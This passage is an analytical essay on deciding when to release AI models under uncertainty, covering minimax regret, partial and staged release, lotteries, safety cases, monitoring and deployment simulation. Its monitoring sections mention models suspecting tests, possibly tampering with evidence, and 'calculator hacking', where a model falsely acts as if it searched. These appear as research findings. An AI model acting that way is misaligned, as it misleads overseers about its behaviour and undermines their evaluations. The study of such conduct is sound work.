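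The result is very different if the lab counts the rival only when it adds up the harms. It might reason that 90% of the harm would happen anyway, and forget that 90% of the benefit would too. Net benefit would then appear to be

1 − 5 × (0.0009 + 0.1u) = 0.9955 − 0.5u,

which is positive for every possible u, so the lab would conclude that it should certainly deploy. There may sometimes be a good reason to treat the two sides differently. Criminals might switch products more readily than ordinary users, for example. But the lab would need evidence for that, because the whole case for release would depend on it.

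A rival can still be a legitimate reason to deploy if its product is worse, as in the earlier case where users would turn to something more dangerous. If the rival's product did a known net harm of 1 per session, holding would result in a loss of 0.9, and the minimax-regret share would rise to 37.1%.

### How OpenAI handled Astra

In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra, an upcoming model, had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. A model at that level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and build working attacks on them without human help.

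OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the precautions the company took while it was still uncertain about Astra. OpenAI required its strictest security for all work involving Astra and began monitoring every use of the model with tools. It had also stopped reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It kept its largest planned training run on hold while it used smaller runs to gather evidence about the models' behaviour. OpenAI acted partly because of its uncertainty about Astra and partly because a July security incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, had already shown weaknesses in its research systems.

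The written rule for a Critical model is to halt development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards. In practice, some work on Astra continued once that work met the new security requirements, while much of the rest stayed paused until engineers could move it to safer systems. This looks more like a partial release applied to training than like maximin, because OpenAI gave up only some progress to hedge between the possibilities that Astra was dangerous and that it was safe.

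By 1 September, further evaluations had settled whether Astra met the Critical threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reported that it did, making it the first OpenAI model to do so. More testing could settle this because Astra had the ability, but no test could prove that its safeguards would withstand everything users might try.

OpenAI could still release a model that reached Critical. It planned to release Astra with stronger safeguards, and by mid-November it had placed two newer models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, at the same level for cybersecurity, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). The threshold determined how much protection a model needed, but OpenAI still had to decide whether its safeguards were sufficient.

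OpenAI uses a much stricter default for individual alarms. If its monitors flag a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the work. A maximin rule is easier to defend here than for a release decision, because briefly pausing one job causes little disruption and staff can resume it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, extends this approach. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI's control system can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt, and that the most advanced research models also stop if the control system becomes unavailable.

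### What a safety case adds

A safety case starts with a claim, such as that a model won't help anyone carry out a major cyberattack. The developer breaks the claim into smaller ones and gives evidence for each. The aviation and nuclear power industries have long used safety cases. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that it is hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aircraft, because each new level of ability brings unexpected complexity. In November, it described a practice in which models and their safeguards must pass a safety review before moving from research to employee use, and again before public release. OpenAI says its demand for stronger evidence slows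 releases.

For a lab with a wide range, a safety case is useful mainly because it forces the lab to write down its linking assumptions. OpenAI's framework lists several claims that a developer might make about a model that could cause harm on its own initiative, and they differ in how much they depend on tests resembling use:

- The model consistently acts on human values, even in new situations. To support this, a lab must assume that good behaviour in tests will carry over to untested traffic.
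- The model lacks the ability to do the harm. This covers untested traffic too, provided the tests brought out everything the model can do.
- The model has no access to anything it would need to do the harm. This depends on how engineers built the system, so the lab can defend it without predicting the model's behaviour.
- Monitors will catch harmful actions in time. This moves the uncertainty from the model to the monitor.

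Suppose the lab in the worked example adds a monitor that stops a share m of the harm in untested traffic. Net benefit becomes 0.955 − 5(1 − m)u, ignoring false alarms and running costs. If m is at least 80.9%, deployment is the right choice for every possible u, so the lab no longer needs to predict how its model behaves in untested traffic. It must instead show that the monitor stops at least 80.9% of the harm in that traffic. This may be easier than predicting the model's behaviour, since the lab can stage attacks on the monitor and count how many it misses, but the lab must still assume that the staged attacks resemble real ones. Running costs also matter. OpenAI estimates that its monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power used by the monitored models.

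For an AI system with wide access to sensitive assets, Anthropic recommends a strong argument that the system won't carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely. The argument could combine limits on what the system can do, monitoring of its behaviour, and evidence that it has no tendency to deceive. Because Claude Mythos 5.2 often suspects it is being tested, a safety case for it has to rely more on restrictions and monitoring, or on evidence that its suspicions don't change its behaviour. Anthropic warns that AI may increasingly be able to detect and manipulate testing, and for its highest threshold it recommends considering whether AI systems have tampered with the evidence.

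### Pass marks as hypothesis tests

The simplest threshold is a pass mark, such as "release the model if it does no harm in 150 test sessions". This is a statistical hypothesis test. The tester starts from a *null hypothesis*, here that the system does at least as much harm as good, and approves the system only if the results would be improbable under that hypothesis.

Regulators have approved medicines in this way for decades. *Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions* (Manski, 2026) describes the usual conventions. Researchers assume that a new treatment is no better than the existing one, and recommend it only if the trial results lead them to reject that assumption. They allow a 5% chance of recommending a treatment that is no better, and usually a 10% to 20% chance of missing an improvement large enough to matter to patients.

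Manski objects that the theory does not justify these percentages, or tolerating one error so much more than the other. A more serious fault is that the percentages stay the same however much is at stake. A 5% chance of approving a system adds 0.005 to expected regret if the system would lose 0.1 per session, but 50 if it would lose 1,000. The standard theory also covers only choices between two options, so it is a poor fit for a lab that could release to some users or add safeguards.

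In the worked example, suppose the lab runs 150 sessions and all real use resembles the tests, so only sampling error remains. A system at the break-even rate of one harm in 50 has a 4.8% chance of showing no harm, so a pass mark of zero harms roughly matches the 5% convention. The table compares that pass mark with one of two harms, which approves the system whenever its harm rate in the test is below break-even.

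| True harm rate | Net benefit | Chance of passing, no harms allowed | Expected regret | Chance of passing, up to two allowed | Expected regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5 | 22% | 0.39 | 81% | 0.10 |
| 3 in 100 | −0.5 | 1% | 0.005 | 17% | 0.08 |

With the conventional pass mark, the lab nearly always rejects the harmful system, but it also rejects the useful one more than three quarters of the time. Although the two systems are equally far from break-even, the expected regret is about 75 times as large for the useful system as for the harmful one. If the pass mark allows two harms, the two regrets are nearly equal.

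A regulator may well want to be this cautious, but the 5% figure doesn't show how cautious it is. When the error in a test is normally distributed, requiring 5% significance minimises maximum regret only for someone who weights regret from deploying a harmful system about 102 times as heavily as regret from holding back a useful one. In the original example with untested traffic, a lab using that weight would release the assistant to 0.23% of its users. A weight of 102 may be right for biological weapons, but nobody chose the 5% threshold with them in mind.

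Some tests for dangerous abilities treat a model as below a threshold unless it scores above a set mark. The null hypothesis is then in effect that the model isn't dangerous, so a weak test favours release. Anthropic reversed this in 2024, when it began to require a positive case that a model was far enough below each threshold. A developer can also correct for this bias by setting the mark very low. Either way, outsiders need to know which error the developer chose to guard against.

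### The case for thresholds

Defenders of thresholds can answer that a regulator has to apply its rule to companies that would rather not be regulated. A published pass mark is simple enough for an outsider to check. The developer doesn't have to reveal its prior, and nobody has to agree on the value of a lost session before deciding whether a model has passed. And because the developer commits to the mark before it sees the results, it can't easily change its standards to suit a model it has already spent heavily on.

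Thresholds also get companies to prepare. Anthropic considers this "forcing function" a past success of its policy, because safety work often competes with commercial priorities and needs several parts of the company to cooperate. According to GovAI, the labs' frameworks also provided a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

This defence is strongest for fixed, measurable thresholds, and the labs have been moving away from those. Anthropic stopped specifying its tests in advance in 2024 because its most accurate ones changed too often. In 2026 it stopped listing the controls that future models would need, calling such lists overly rigid, and now recommends strong arguments instead. It also revised its threshold for automated research in April and again in July, admitting that it had "proven difficult to operationalize". Each change may have made the policy more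 accurate, but outsiders can check a score much more easily than a strong argument. Anthropic acknowledges this problem and thinks third parties should ultimately decide which arguments are adequate, because developers may disagree widely about what counts as a good one.

Regulators could address Manski's criticism and still use pass marks. They could work out which mark gives the smallest maximum regret, taking the size of the losses into account, and publish only that mark. Companies would face a rule as simple as the present one. In the 150-session test, the regulator would announce that a system could do harm up to twice and still pass, instead of never.

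That would fix the error rates but not the gap between testing and actual use. On tested traffic, the assistant in the worked example has an 86% chance of passing one version of the test and a greater than 99% chance of passing the other, whether u is 0 or 1.

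## Whether a partial release is a real compromise

A pass mark gives a regulator two options, approve or reject. In the worked example, the minimax regret choice is instead to release the system to 19.1% of users. This result depends on the assumption that benefit and harm grow in proportion to use, which is roughly true for everyday mistakes. For some other harms, a small release is nearly as dangerous as a large one, and the lab would do better to choose between releasing to everyone and releasing to no one.

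### Manski's case for splitting a population

*Diversified Policy Choice with Partial Knowledge of Policy Effectiveness* (Manski, 2009) starts from an imaginary disease, X-pox, which infects a whole community and kills everyone who goes untreated. Researchers have two treatments and know that exactly one of them works, but not which, and taking both is fatal. A health agency that gives everyone the same treatment saves the whole community or nobody. If it gives each treatment to half the people, half the community is certain to live, a hedge that isn't available to an individual patient. Manski thinks a reasonable person could defend either policy.

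The case for splitting is stronger if some people fall ill later. The first wave of patients then serves as a randomised experiment, and the agency can give everyone in the second wave the treatment that worked. Manski calls this *adaptive diversification*. In each period the agency applies minimax regret again, using what it has learned so far.

His example is a summer programme for pupils about to enter high school. Without it, pupils complete an average of 2.7 of the four grades on time. The average with the programme is unknown at first and could be anything from 0 to 4. Each year the district sees how many of the first pupils passed another grade, which narrows the range.

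| Years of results | Possible average with the programme | Share of new pupils enrolled |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 4 | 32.5% |
| 1 | 0.9 to 3.9 | 40% |
| 2 | 1.7 to 3.7 | 50% |
| 3 | 2.4 to 3.4 | 70% |
| 4 | 3.1 | 100% |

The district does as well as it can for each year's pupils by the minimax-regret standard. The evidence is a by-product, so the district never asks one year's pupils to make a sacrifice for the next.

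The lab in the worked example could learn much faster. Suppose full deployment would mean a million sessions a week. A release to 19.1% of users would then include about 19,100 sessions a week of the kind that the tests left out. If u, the harm rate in those sessions, were 0.01, the lab would see about 190 harms in the first week. It could then estimate that u was between roughly 0.009 and 0.011, and deploy to everyone the following week. If u were 1, the lab would also learn that after a week, and its loss for the week would be 0.773 per potential session instead of the 4.045 expected under full deployment.

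### Partial approval and staged release

Manski proposed the same approach for medicines in *Adaptive Partial Drug Approval* (2009). In the United States, only trial patients, usually a few thousand at most, can take a new drug before the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether to approve it. Afterwards, either any patient can or nobody can. Manski points out that the FDA can correct some wrongful approvals by watching for side effects, but a wrongful rejection may be permanent, because a drug that nobody takes produces no more data.

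Under the proposal, the FDA would license a firm to sell a limited quantity for a limited time while trials continued, and would adjust the limit as results came in. The trials would run longer than they do now so that researchers could, for instance, count heart attacks instead of measuring cholesterol. The FDA would then make a final yes-or-no decision. Manski considers this second best. Ideally the agency would randomly assign all patients to the old drug or the new one, but under a sales licence patients and doctors decide who gets the new drug. He leaves open how the scheme would affect firms' willingness to develop drugs.

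The blog Healthcare Economist objects that a limited release is hard to defend politically, because a drug that works shouldn't be rationed and one that may be harmful shouldn't be sold at all. But the proposal is for a regulator who doesn't know whether the drug works or is harmful, and this objection applies only to one who does. The blog also doubts that any expert could tell whether 1,000 or 1,200 doses would be best. That is fair, but the exact number may not matter much. In the worked example, releasing to 17% or 21% of users instead of 19.1% would raise the lab's largest regret from 0.773 to at most 0.85.

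AI developers already release some models in stages. In 2019 OpenAI published its language model GPT-2 in four steps over nine months, from the smallest version to the largest, and looked for misuse along the way. It reported no strong evidence of misuse when it released the largest. The timing resembles Manski's plan, but OpenAI limited what the model could do rather than how many people had it, since anyone could download the small version on the first day. There was no comparison group, and an absence of misuse with a weak model is poor evidence about a stronger one. OpenAI could have cancelled later releases at any point, but it could not recall versions that people had already downloaded.

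More recently, OpenAI has let employees use a model before the public, which limits the number of users. But employees are probably among the people least likely to misuse it, so the lab learns more about ordinary errors than about attacks. A lab that lets in volunteers or paying customers first has a milder version of the same problem. To learn about all its users, it would have to pick the early ones at random.

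### What the argument needs

Manski's argument works best when four conditions hold. They fit some kinds of harm much better than others.

| Condition | Ordinary errors | Misuse by a few people | Published weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm is proportional to the share released | Roughly | Only if each misuse does separate, limited harm | No, one download can supply everyone |
| Effects stay with the users | Mostly | No, the victims are usually other people | No |
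| The lab sees outcomes in time | Usually, except for slow harms | Often not, because attackers hide | Rarely, because the lab has no usage records |
| The lab can reverse the decision | Usually | It can withdraw access but not undo an attack | No |

A partial release comes closest to a real compromise when the harms are ordinary errors, such as bad tax advice. Twice as many users will get about twice as many wrong answers, some users will complain, and the lab can switch the assistant off. But Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, suggest that schools might be unable to stop using language models even after it became clear that pupils were learning less.

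Manski concedes that splitting a population may be impossible when effects spread from one person to another. His example is carbon emissions. A government could regulate some firms and not others, but they would all share the same climate. Even with spillovers, a partial release can still limit harm. If an assistant fills the internet with false claims in proportion to its use, releasing it to a fifth of users causes only a fifth of the damage. But the lab can't measure that damage by comparing users with non-users, because both groups read the same false claims.

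How much a partial release limits misuse depends on whether each misuser does separate damage. If a thousand fraudsters would each cheat a few victims, giving access to a fifth of them causes about a fifth of the fraud. But if any one misuser could start an epidemic, the lab has to keep all of them out.

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who has a copy can run or alter the model. If a lab gives the weights to a fifth of applicants and one of them posts the file online, the lab has released the model to everyone. It can't withdraw the file and will see little of what people do with it.

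### When any access causes the whole loss

Suppose releasing a model to a share d of users brings a benefit of d. If the model is dangerous, any release also causes a loss of 3, however small d is. A full release is then worth 1 if the model is safe and −2 if it is dangerous, and a release to half of users is worth 0.5 or −2.5.

| Option | Regret if safe | Regret if dangerous | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
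| Hold | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Release to half of users | 0.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Release to everyone | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Lottery: release to everyone with probability 1/3 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

The half release has the highest maximum regret in the table, and smaller releases have even higher ones. A release to 1% of users has a maximum regret of 2.99, because it risks the entire loss for almost none of the benefit. Full release dominates every partial release, since it does better whether the model is safe or dangerous.

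The lottery, by contrast, avoids the loss two times out of three. Its figures are averages over the draw, and the probability of 1/3 makes them equal in the two states. The lottery is the best option in the table and the partial release is the worst because the loss is not proportional to use. If it were, a release to a third of users would have the same largest regret as the lottery, 0.67, and the lab could treat the two as interchangeable.

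Many real cases fall somewhere in between. Suppose the loss of 3 occurs only if at least one of n attackers gets access, and the lab picks its users at random, so that each attacker gets in with probability d. The largest regret is smallest when the chance that any attacker gets in is exactly one third, which means

d = 1 − (2/3)^(1/n).

With one attacker, the lab should release to a third of users, and its largest regret is 0.67. With ten attackers, it should release to 4% of users, and its largest regret is 0.96. With a hundred, it should release to 0.4%, and its largest regret is 0.996. The last two are only slightly below the regret of 1 it would get by holding. An attacker who opens many accounts counts as many attackers, so the true number of attackers is probably higher than the lab thinks.

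Splitting traffic between two models can carry a different risk from choosing one of them by lottery. Choo, Goldberg and Teh (2026), in *Learning Unanimously Acceptable Lotteries via Queries*, look for a mix of deployment options that meets every stakeholder's minimum standard. In one of their examples, each option is unacceptable to at least one of three stakeholders, but all three accept a lottery that gives the options chances of 25%, 60% and 15%. They suggest that a lab could create such a mix by sending 90% of its traffic to a strong but risky model and 10% to a safer one. For a stakeholder who cares about the average request, this split is equivalent to a lottery with the same odds. The two differ for a harm that needs only one success, because the lottery has a 10% chance of avoiding the risky model entirely, while the split always deploys it.

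### Whether a regulator could defend a lottery

Governments make some decisions by chance. Manski lists tax audits, airport screening, jury service, the Vietnam draft and the US green card lottery. But in those cases chance determines which individuals are selected, while a release lottery would decide one outcome for everybody.

A regulator judging many unrelated systems could defend a lottery fairly well, because it would in effect be diversifying across systems instead of across users. If it faced 300 systems, each with the payoffs above, a one-in-three lottery would release about 100. Its average regret would be close to 0.67 per system whether all were safe or all were dangerous.

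The regulator can take little comfort from average regret when it is deciding on a single system. If it releases a model that turns out to be dangerous, its regret is 2, and it has to explain to the victims that it decided by lottery. Squaring regret before averaging it, as Kitagawa, Lee and Qiu do, would cut the chance of release from 1/3 to 1/5. A lottery is also a poor experiment. If the system is withheld, nobody learns anything from its use, and if it is released, there is no group without access for comparison.

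Labs could also enter the same model more than once, and three entries would give a 70% chance of winning at least once. If ten labs had models with the same dangerous ability and each had its own draw, the chance that at least one model would be released would be 98%, which is nearly the same as having no rule. The regulator would have to hold a single draw covering all systems that shared the danger, and refuse to repeat it. It would also have to publish the odds beforehand, since otherwise nobody could tell a fair draw from a decision the regulator didn't want to explain.

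### Treating like users differently

A lottery over full release is easier to defend than a partial release in one respect, because everyone gets the same access. Manski reports that people readily accept diversification for investors and firms but find it controversial for treatments given to people, objecting that it violates equal treatment of equals.

He replies that the principle has two meanings. If the lab picks 19.1% of its users at random, it treats them equally beforehand, because each has the same chance, but unequally afterwards, because only some get the assistant. Democracies usually insist on equality afterwards, as when two people with the same income owe the same tax. But they also accept randomised medical trials when doctors don't know which treatment is better, and in the x-pox case strict equality afterwards would mean that either everyone lives or everyone dies.

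Manski doesn't claim that this settles the objection. He gives it weight by subtracting a fixed penalty from the value of any policy that treats like people differently. In the worked example, the largest regret is about 0.18 lower for the partial release than for holding, so the lab should hold if the penalty per session is larger than that.

The reply doesn't cover a harder case, in which an assistant harms people who don't use it. A random draw gives everyone an equal chance of access, but those who lose the draw still share the risk. They may reasonably complain even though the draw was fair.

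### Steps that cannot be undone

In the earlier case, a Bayesian lab with a single prior deployed to everyone or to no one, because it made one decision and learned nothing afterwards. If it can learn, and some steps are permanent, it may prefer to wait or to release to only some users.

In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), Arrow and Fisher studied the problem for land that could never return to its natural state once developed. Claude Henry published a related analysis the same year. Their idea, *quasi-option value*, is the value of what a decision-maker learns by delaying an irreversible step. According to the OECD, it arises only when there is uncertainty, irreversibility and a chance to learn.

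Suppose a full release is worth 1 a year if the model is safe and −2 a year if it is dangerous, and that this time the value is proportional to use. The chance of danger is 30%, so a year of full release has an expected value of 0.1. The model will be useful for two years, and the lab may learn after the first whether it is dangerous. The table gives the expected total over both years.

| Option | Truth emerges with time | Truth emerges only through use |
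|---|---|---|
| Release to everyone, can withdraw | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Release to everyone, can't withdraw | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Wait a year, then decide | 0.7 | 0.1 |

If the lab can't withdraw the model after release and will learn the truth even if it doesn't release it, it should wait, even though releasing now has a positive expected value. Waiting without learning would be worth 0.1 and waiting with learning is worth 0.7, so the quasi-option value is 0.6. If the lab can withdraw the model, it should release now, because it gets a year of expected benefit and can still act on what it learns.

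If we can learn how harmful a system is only by using it, waiting achieves nothing. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, stress that Arrow and Fisher assumed the information would arrive whether or not anyone developed the land. Even under that assumption, *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that the preference for flexibility can fail for people who are very reluctant to shift consumption from one period to another.

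In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024), the economist Joshua Gans examined the case where learning requires use. The chance of detecting a harm in the first period equals the share of adoption. With the numbers above and no way to withdraw, a release to a share d is worth 0.1 + 0.7d − 0.6d². This value peaks at 0.30 when d is about 58%, which is more than either waiting or full release would bring. So even a lab that maximises expected value can have a good reason for a partial release. The lab gives up some benefit now so that fewer people are stuck with the model if it is dangerous.

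If the lab can withdraw the model, Gans's argument favours a full release, sometimes even when the first year's expected value is negative. With a 40% chance of danger, the first year has an expected value of −0.2, but the second has an expected value of 0.6 because the lab continues only if the model is safe. The option to withdraw doesn't help if any access would cause the whole loss, because the lab would discover the danger only after the loss had occurred.

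### Gradual adoption across an economy

Acemoglu and Lensman apply similar reasoning to how fast an economy should adopt a technology like AI. Each sector can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new one may have disastrous uses. If it does, some sectors that have adopted it can't switch back, and the damage is greater the more the technology has improved. A sector should switch when its immediate gain exceeds the expected harm from being unable to switch back.

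As years pass without a disaster, the planner becomes more confident that there won't be one. In one illustration, the technology initially has a 20% chance of being disastrous, and if it is, the disaster takes 20 years on average to arrive. After 20 quiet years the chance has fallen to about 8%, and after 40 to about 3%. Half of the sectors using the technology would be unable to switch back, and damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output. The sectors that could do the least damage adopt the technology first.

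If the old technology improves at 2% a year and the new one at 2.6%, full adoption takes about 40 years. If the new one improves at 3.8%, full adoption takes almost 60. Faster progress slows adoption because the potential damage grows with the technology. It also makes distant benefits a larger part of the total, so a short delay sacrifices relatively little of the benefit. The planner in this model is risk-neutral, so its caution comes entirely from irreversibility and learning.

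The long delays result partly from the assumption that the two technologies start out equally good. Switching gains nothing at first, and by Acemoglu and Lensman's formula no sector switches for about 18 years in the slower case. If the new technology were more than 25% better from the start, the least dangerous sectors should adopt it immediately. Acemoglu and Lensman say that there is huge uncertainty about the right values.

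In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, unregulated firms usually adopt the technology too quickly because they bear only part of the damage. They may also adopt it in the wrong order, since a use that is very harmful to society can be profitable. In the model, a regulator can improve on this by letting low-damage sectors choose freely and barring the others until the technology has a longer safe record.

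Gans objects to the assumption that people can learn about the danger simply by waiting. Acemoglu and Lensman defend it by arguing that people can recognise many misuses before a technology is widespread. They accept that early adoption might teach society more, and suggest that future work consider trying the technology in a few sectors. The dispute also matters for a lab, because one that holds back its model while researchers study it in secure conditions may learn about a dangerous ability but will learn little about requests that nobody has thought of.

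Their kind of gradual adoption also differs from Manski's. Each sector switches completely, in an order that depends on how much damage the technology could do there. In the worked example, the lab would release the assistant for office work before open-ended conversation. It would have no reason to draw lots among office users, so none of them could complain that a colleague doing the same work got access and they didn't.

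## Whether better evaluations can settle the decision

A lab can learn what harms its assistant causes by releasing it to some users, but it would rather find out before release. Running more of the existing tests won't help, but researchers have recently developed several tests of a new kind that might.

### What narrower bounds are worth

Suppose the lab in the worked example finds a way to test half of its untested traffic, and the harm rate there is the same 0.001 as elsewhere. Only 5% of use is now untested, so

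v = 1 − 50 × (0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05u) = 0.9525 − 2.5u.

The bounds on net benefit narrow from [−4.045, 0.955] to [−1.5475, 0.9525]. Under minimax regret, the lab should now release to 38.1% of users instead of 19.1%, and its largest regret falls from 0.773 to 0.590. Running a million more prompts of the old kind instead would have left its largest regret at 0.773.

The lab can count on this improvement before it sees the results. If the newly tested traffic is more harmful, the lab will be closer to a clear decision to hold. At a harm rate of 0.1 in that traffic, the largest regret would be 0.506. At 0.382 or above it would be zero, because the lab should then hold whatever the remaining traffic is like. The largest regret is therefore never more than about 0.590. If full deployment means a million sessions a week, the reduction of 0.183 is worth 183,000 sessions for each week of deployment,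 and a lab that minimises maximum regret should be willing to give up as much as that to run the tests.

The tests don't have to be large. If a hundred sessions of the new kind showed no harm, we could say with 95% confidence that the harm rate in that traffic is below 3%. The remaining uncertainty about that rate would make v uncertain by only about 0.07.

The table shows what happens as the lab tests more of its traffic and keeps finding a harm rate of 0.001.

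| Share of use still untested | Bounds on v | Share of users to release to | Largest regret | Largest regret if the lab can only deploy or hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −4.045 to 0.955 | 19.1% | 0.773 | 0.955 |
| 5% | −1.548 to 0.953 | 38.1% | 0.590 | 0.953 |
| 3% | −0.549 to 0.952 | 63.4% | 0.348 | 0.549 |
| 1.9% | 0.001 to 0.951 | 100% | 0 | 0 |

Testing becomes more valuable as the lab gets closer to a decision. The first five percentage points reduce the largest regret by about 0.04 each, and the last one by about 0.3. A lab that can only deploy or hold gains almost nothing from testing half of the untested traffic, because it would still hold. A maximin lab gains nothing until it reaches the bottom row. A Bayesian lab gains only if the results might change its decision, so testing is worth little to it if it is already confident that u is small.

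We saw earlier that someone with a set of priors can sometimes do better by ignoring information. *Partially Identified Ambiguity* (2026) proves that this doesn't happen for one kind of robust Bayesian whose ambiguity comes from partial identification. For this decision-maker, a more informative experiment is worth at least as much as a less informative one, but it may not be worth any more, as in the example of the million extra prompts.

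### Checking whether the evidence settles the action

Before running new tests, a lab can check whether its existing results settle the decision. *Deployment-complete benchmarking* (Mansouri and Arai, 2026) proposes grouping all the possible systems that would produce the same test results. If every system in the group calls for the same action, the lab can decide from the results it has. If two of them call for different actions, no score or confidence measure calculated from those results can determine which action is right. In the paper's worked example, two assistants differ in a variable that the tests don't reveal, so they produce the same test record even though the lab should deploy one and hold the other.

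Mansouri and Arai also give a less strict version, in which the evidence is good enough if some action has a regret of at most ε for every system in the group. This uses the minimax-regret calculation to judge the tests instead of to choose an action. If partial release is possible, the lab's original tests are good enough for an ε of 0.8 but not for 0.6. Once the lab has tested half of the remaining traffic, the evidence is good enough for 0.6 too.

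Mansouri and Arai tested the idea on data from toxicology and materials science, not on data about language models. In the toxicology data, the evidence was a chemical compound's results in seven laboratory tests, and the decision depended on its result in an eighth. In the materials data, the evidence was a model's prediction of how much energy it takes to form a material, and the decision depended on the material's band gap, an electronic property.

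The paper compared two policies. One always acted on the benchmark, choosing the action that had been right for most similar cases. The other, *certify-then-acquire*, acted on the benchmark only if the same action had been right for all similar cases and, in the toxicology data, there were at least 50 of them. Otherwise it measured the missing outcome.

| | Toxicology | Materials |
|---|---|---|
| False decisions, always acting on the benchmark | 1.19% | 20.3% |
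| False decisions, certify-then-acquire | 0.027% | 0.128% |
| Cases decided without a further measurement | 0.66% | 2.46% |
| Break-even cost of a measurement, as a share of the cost of a false decision | 1.18% | 20.7% |

The fall in errors is less impressive than it looks, because certify-then-acquire measured the answer in more than 97% of cases. This also explains why the break-even costs are so close to the original error rates. When nearly every case is measured, each measurement can cost at most about as much as the average error it prevents. A chemist who measured everything would take only slightly more measurements and make no errors. The experiment does show that the benchmarks had settled very little.

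The choice of what to measure next matters more. In another experiment on materials, Mansouri and Arai allowed one extra measurement. When they chose the one that would resolve the most decisions, they could decide 72.0% of cases, with false decisions in 0.54%. When they chose the one most like the existing benchmark, or the most uncertain one, they could decide only 15.1%, with false decisions in 3.69%. This was an easy test for the first method, which picked another calculation of the band gap, while the other two picked the old benchmark quantity with noise added. Still, a lab that expands its test suite by paraphrasing old prompts is making the same poor choice of repeating an old measurement.

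Good calibration on the old tests doesn't solve the problem either. In a simulation, Mansouri and Arai built prediction intervals designed to contain the true value 95% of the time. The intervals contained it 94.98% of the time for the kind of outcome the benchmark measured, but only 10.07% for the outcome that mattered in deployment.

Certify-then-acquire is hard to apply to AI because a lab can't observe its assistant in real use before deploying it, whereas a chemist can run the eighth test before anyone is exposed to the compound. The lab has to find a close substitute for that observation.

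### Replaying real conversations

A lab that already has an assistant in service has a record of what people really ask. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, use such a record to forecast how often a new OpenAI model will misbehave:

1. They pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model, keep everything up to that message, and delete what follows.
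2. The new model writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour.
4. They fix the instructions for the graders, which are language models, and count how often each kind of misbehaviour occurs. That rate is the forecast.
5. After release, they run the same graders on real traffic and compare the results.

The study analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026, tracking 20 behaviours that ranged from hateful content to lying about the results of using a tool. The researchers revised their forecasts for GPT-5.4, the latest model, after its release but fixed them before looking at the real rates. Their forecasts for earlier models were retrospective.

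The simplest forecast is whether a behaviour will become more or less common. Williams and colleagues compared their simulation with one of OpenAI's existing evaluations, which uses prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. Both methods covered 13 cases in which the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them (92%) and the existing evaluation in 7 (54%), though the percentages are rough with so few cases. Three of the existing evaluation's six misses were ties, because it found no extremist replies from either the old model or the new one. With smaller changes included, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the existing evaluation in 16.

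The forecasts of the rates themselves were less accurate, generally within a factor of two to five of the real rate. Before seeing the results, Williams and colleagues had registered the hypothesis that their forecasts for GPT-5.4 would be more accurate than repeating the previous model's rates. The data did not support this hypothesis. The simulation did better for 11 of the 20 behaviours but slightly worse on average (p = 0.66). Williams and colleagues corrected and reported a copying error that had at first made the simulation look better in this comparison.

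The simulation gave a better forecast than repeating the previous rate for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only 3 of the other 9. Repeating the old rate works well when the new model behaves much like the old one, but a lab most needs a forecast when the new model behaves differently. The lab doesn't know in advance which case it is in.

The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Repeating the previous rate would have been wrong by a factor of about three. Williams and colleagues blame most of their large errors on differences between the simulation's software and ChatGPT's. They estimate that with perfectly matched software, the largest error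 would have been a factor of about 2.5. They say they have since fixed the main problem, but only forecasts for later models can show how much this helped.

Five of the forecasts for GPT-5.4 were also off by more than a factor of two, and all five were too low. A lab should therefore allow more for the true rate being above its forecast than below it. Suppose the lab in the worked example forecasts an overall harm rate of 0.001. If the true rate could be up to five times as high, it is at most 0.005, well below the break-even rate of 0.02, and the lab should deploy. If it could be up to 21 times as high, it might be 0.021, which is above the break-even rate, and the lab faces ambiguity again.

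### Which assumptions simulation replaces

Deployment simulation samples what current users do, including things nobody thought to test, so it doesn't rely on testers' prompts being representative of real use. It still assumes that people will have the same kinds of conversation with the new model as they had with the old one. If 3% of the new assistant's use were unlike anything people did with the old one, 3% of its traffic would be untested, as in the third row of the earlier table.

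That assumption held up fairly well between models in the GPT-5 series, but Williams and colleagues caution that their results don't show what would happen after a sudden jump in capability. An assistant that is much better at hacking will attract requests that nobody bothered to make before. The sample can also miss existing uses. Theirs left out business customers, developers using OpenAI's API, conversations with attached files, and users who hadn't agreed to share their data. If a release includes these uses, that part of its traffic is untested.

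The lab also still has to trust its graders. And because it sees only one new reply per conversation, the simulation misses any harm that reply would have led to a few messages later. Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement when they simulated several messages.

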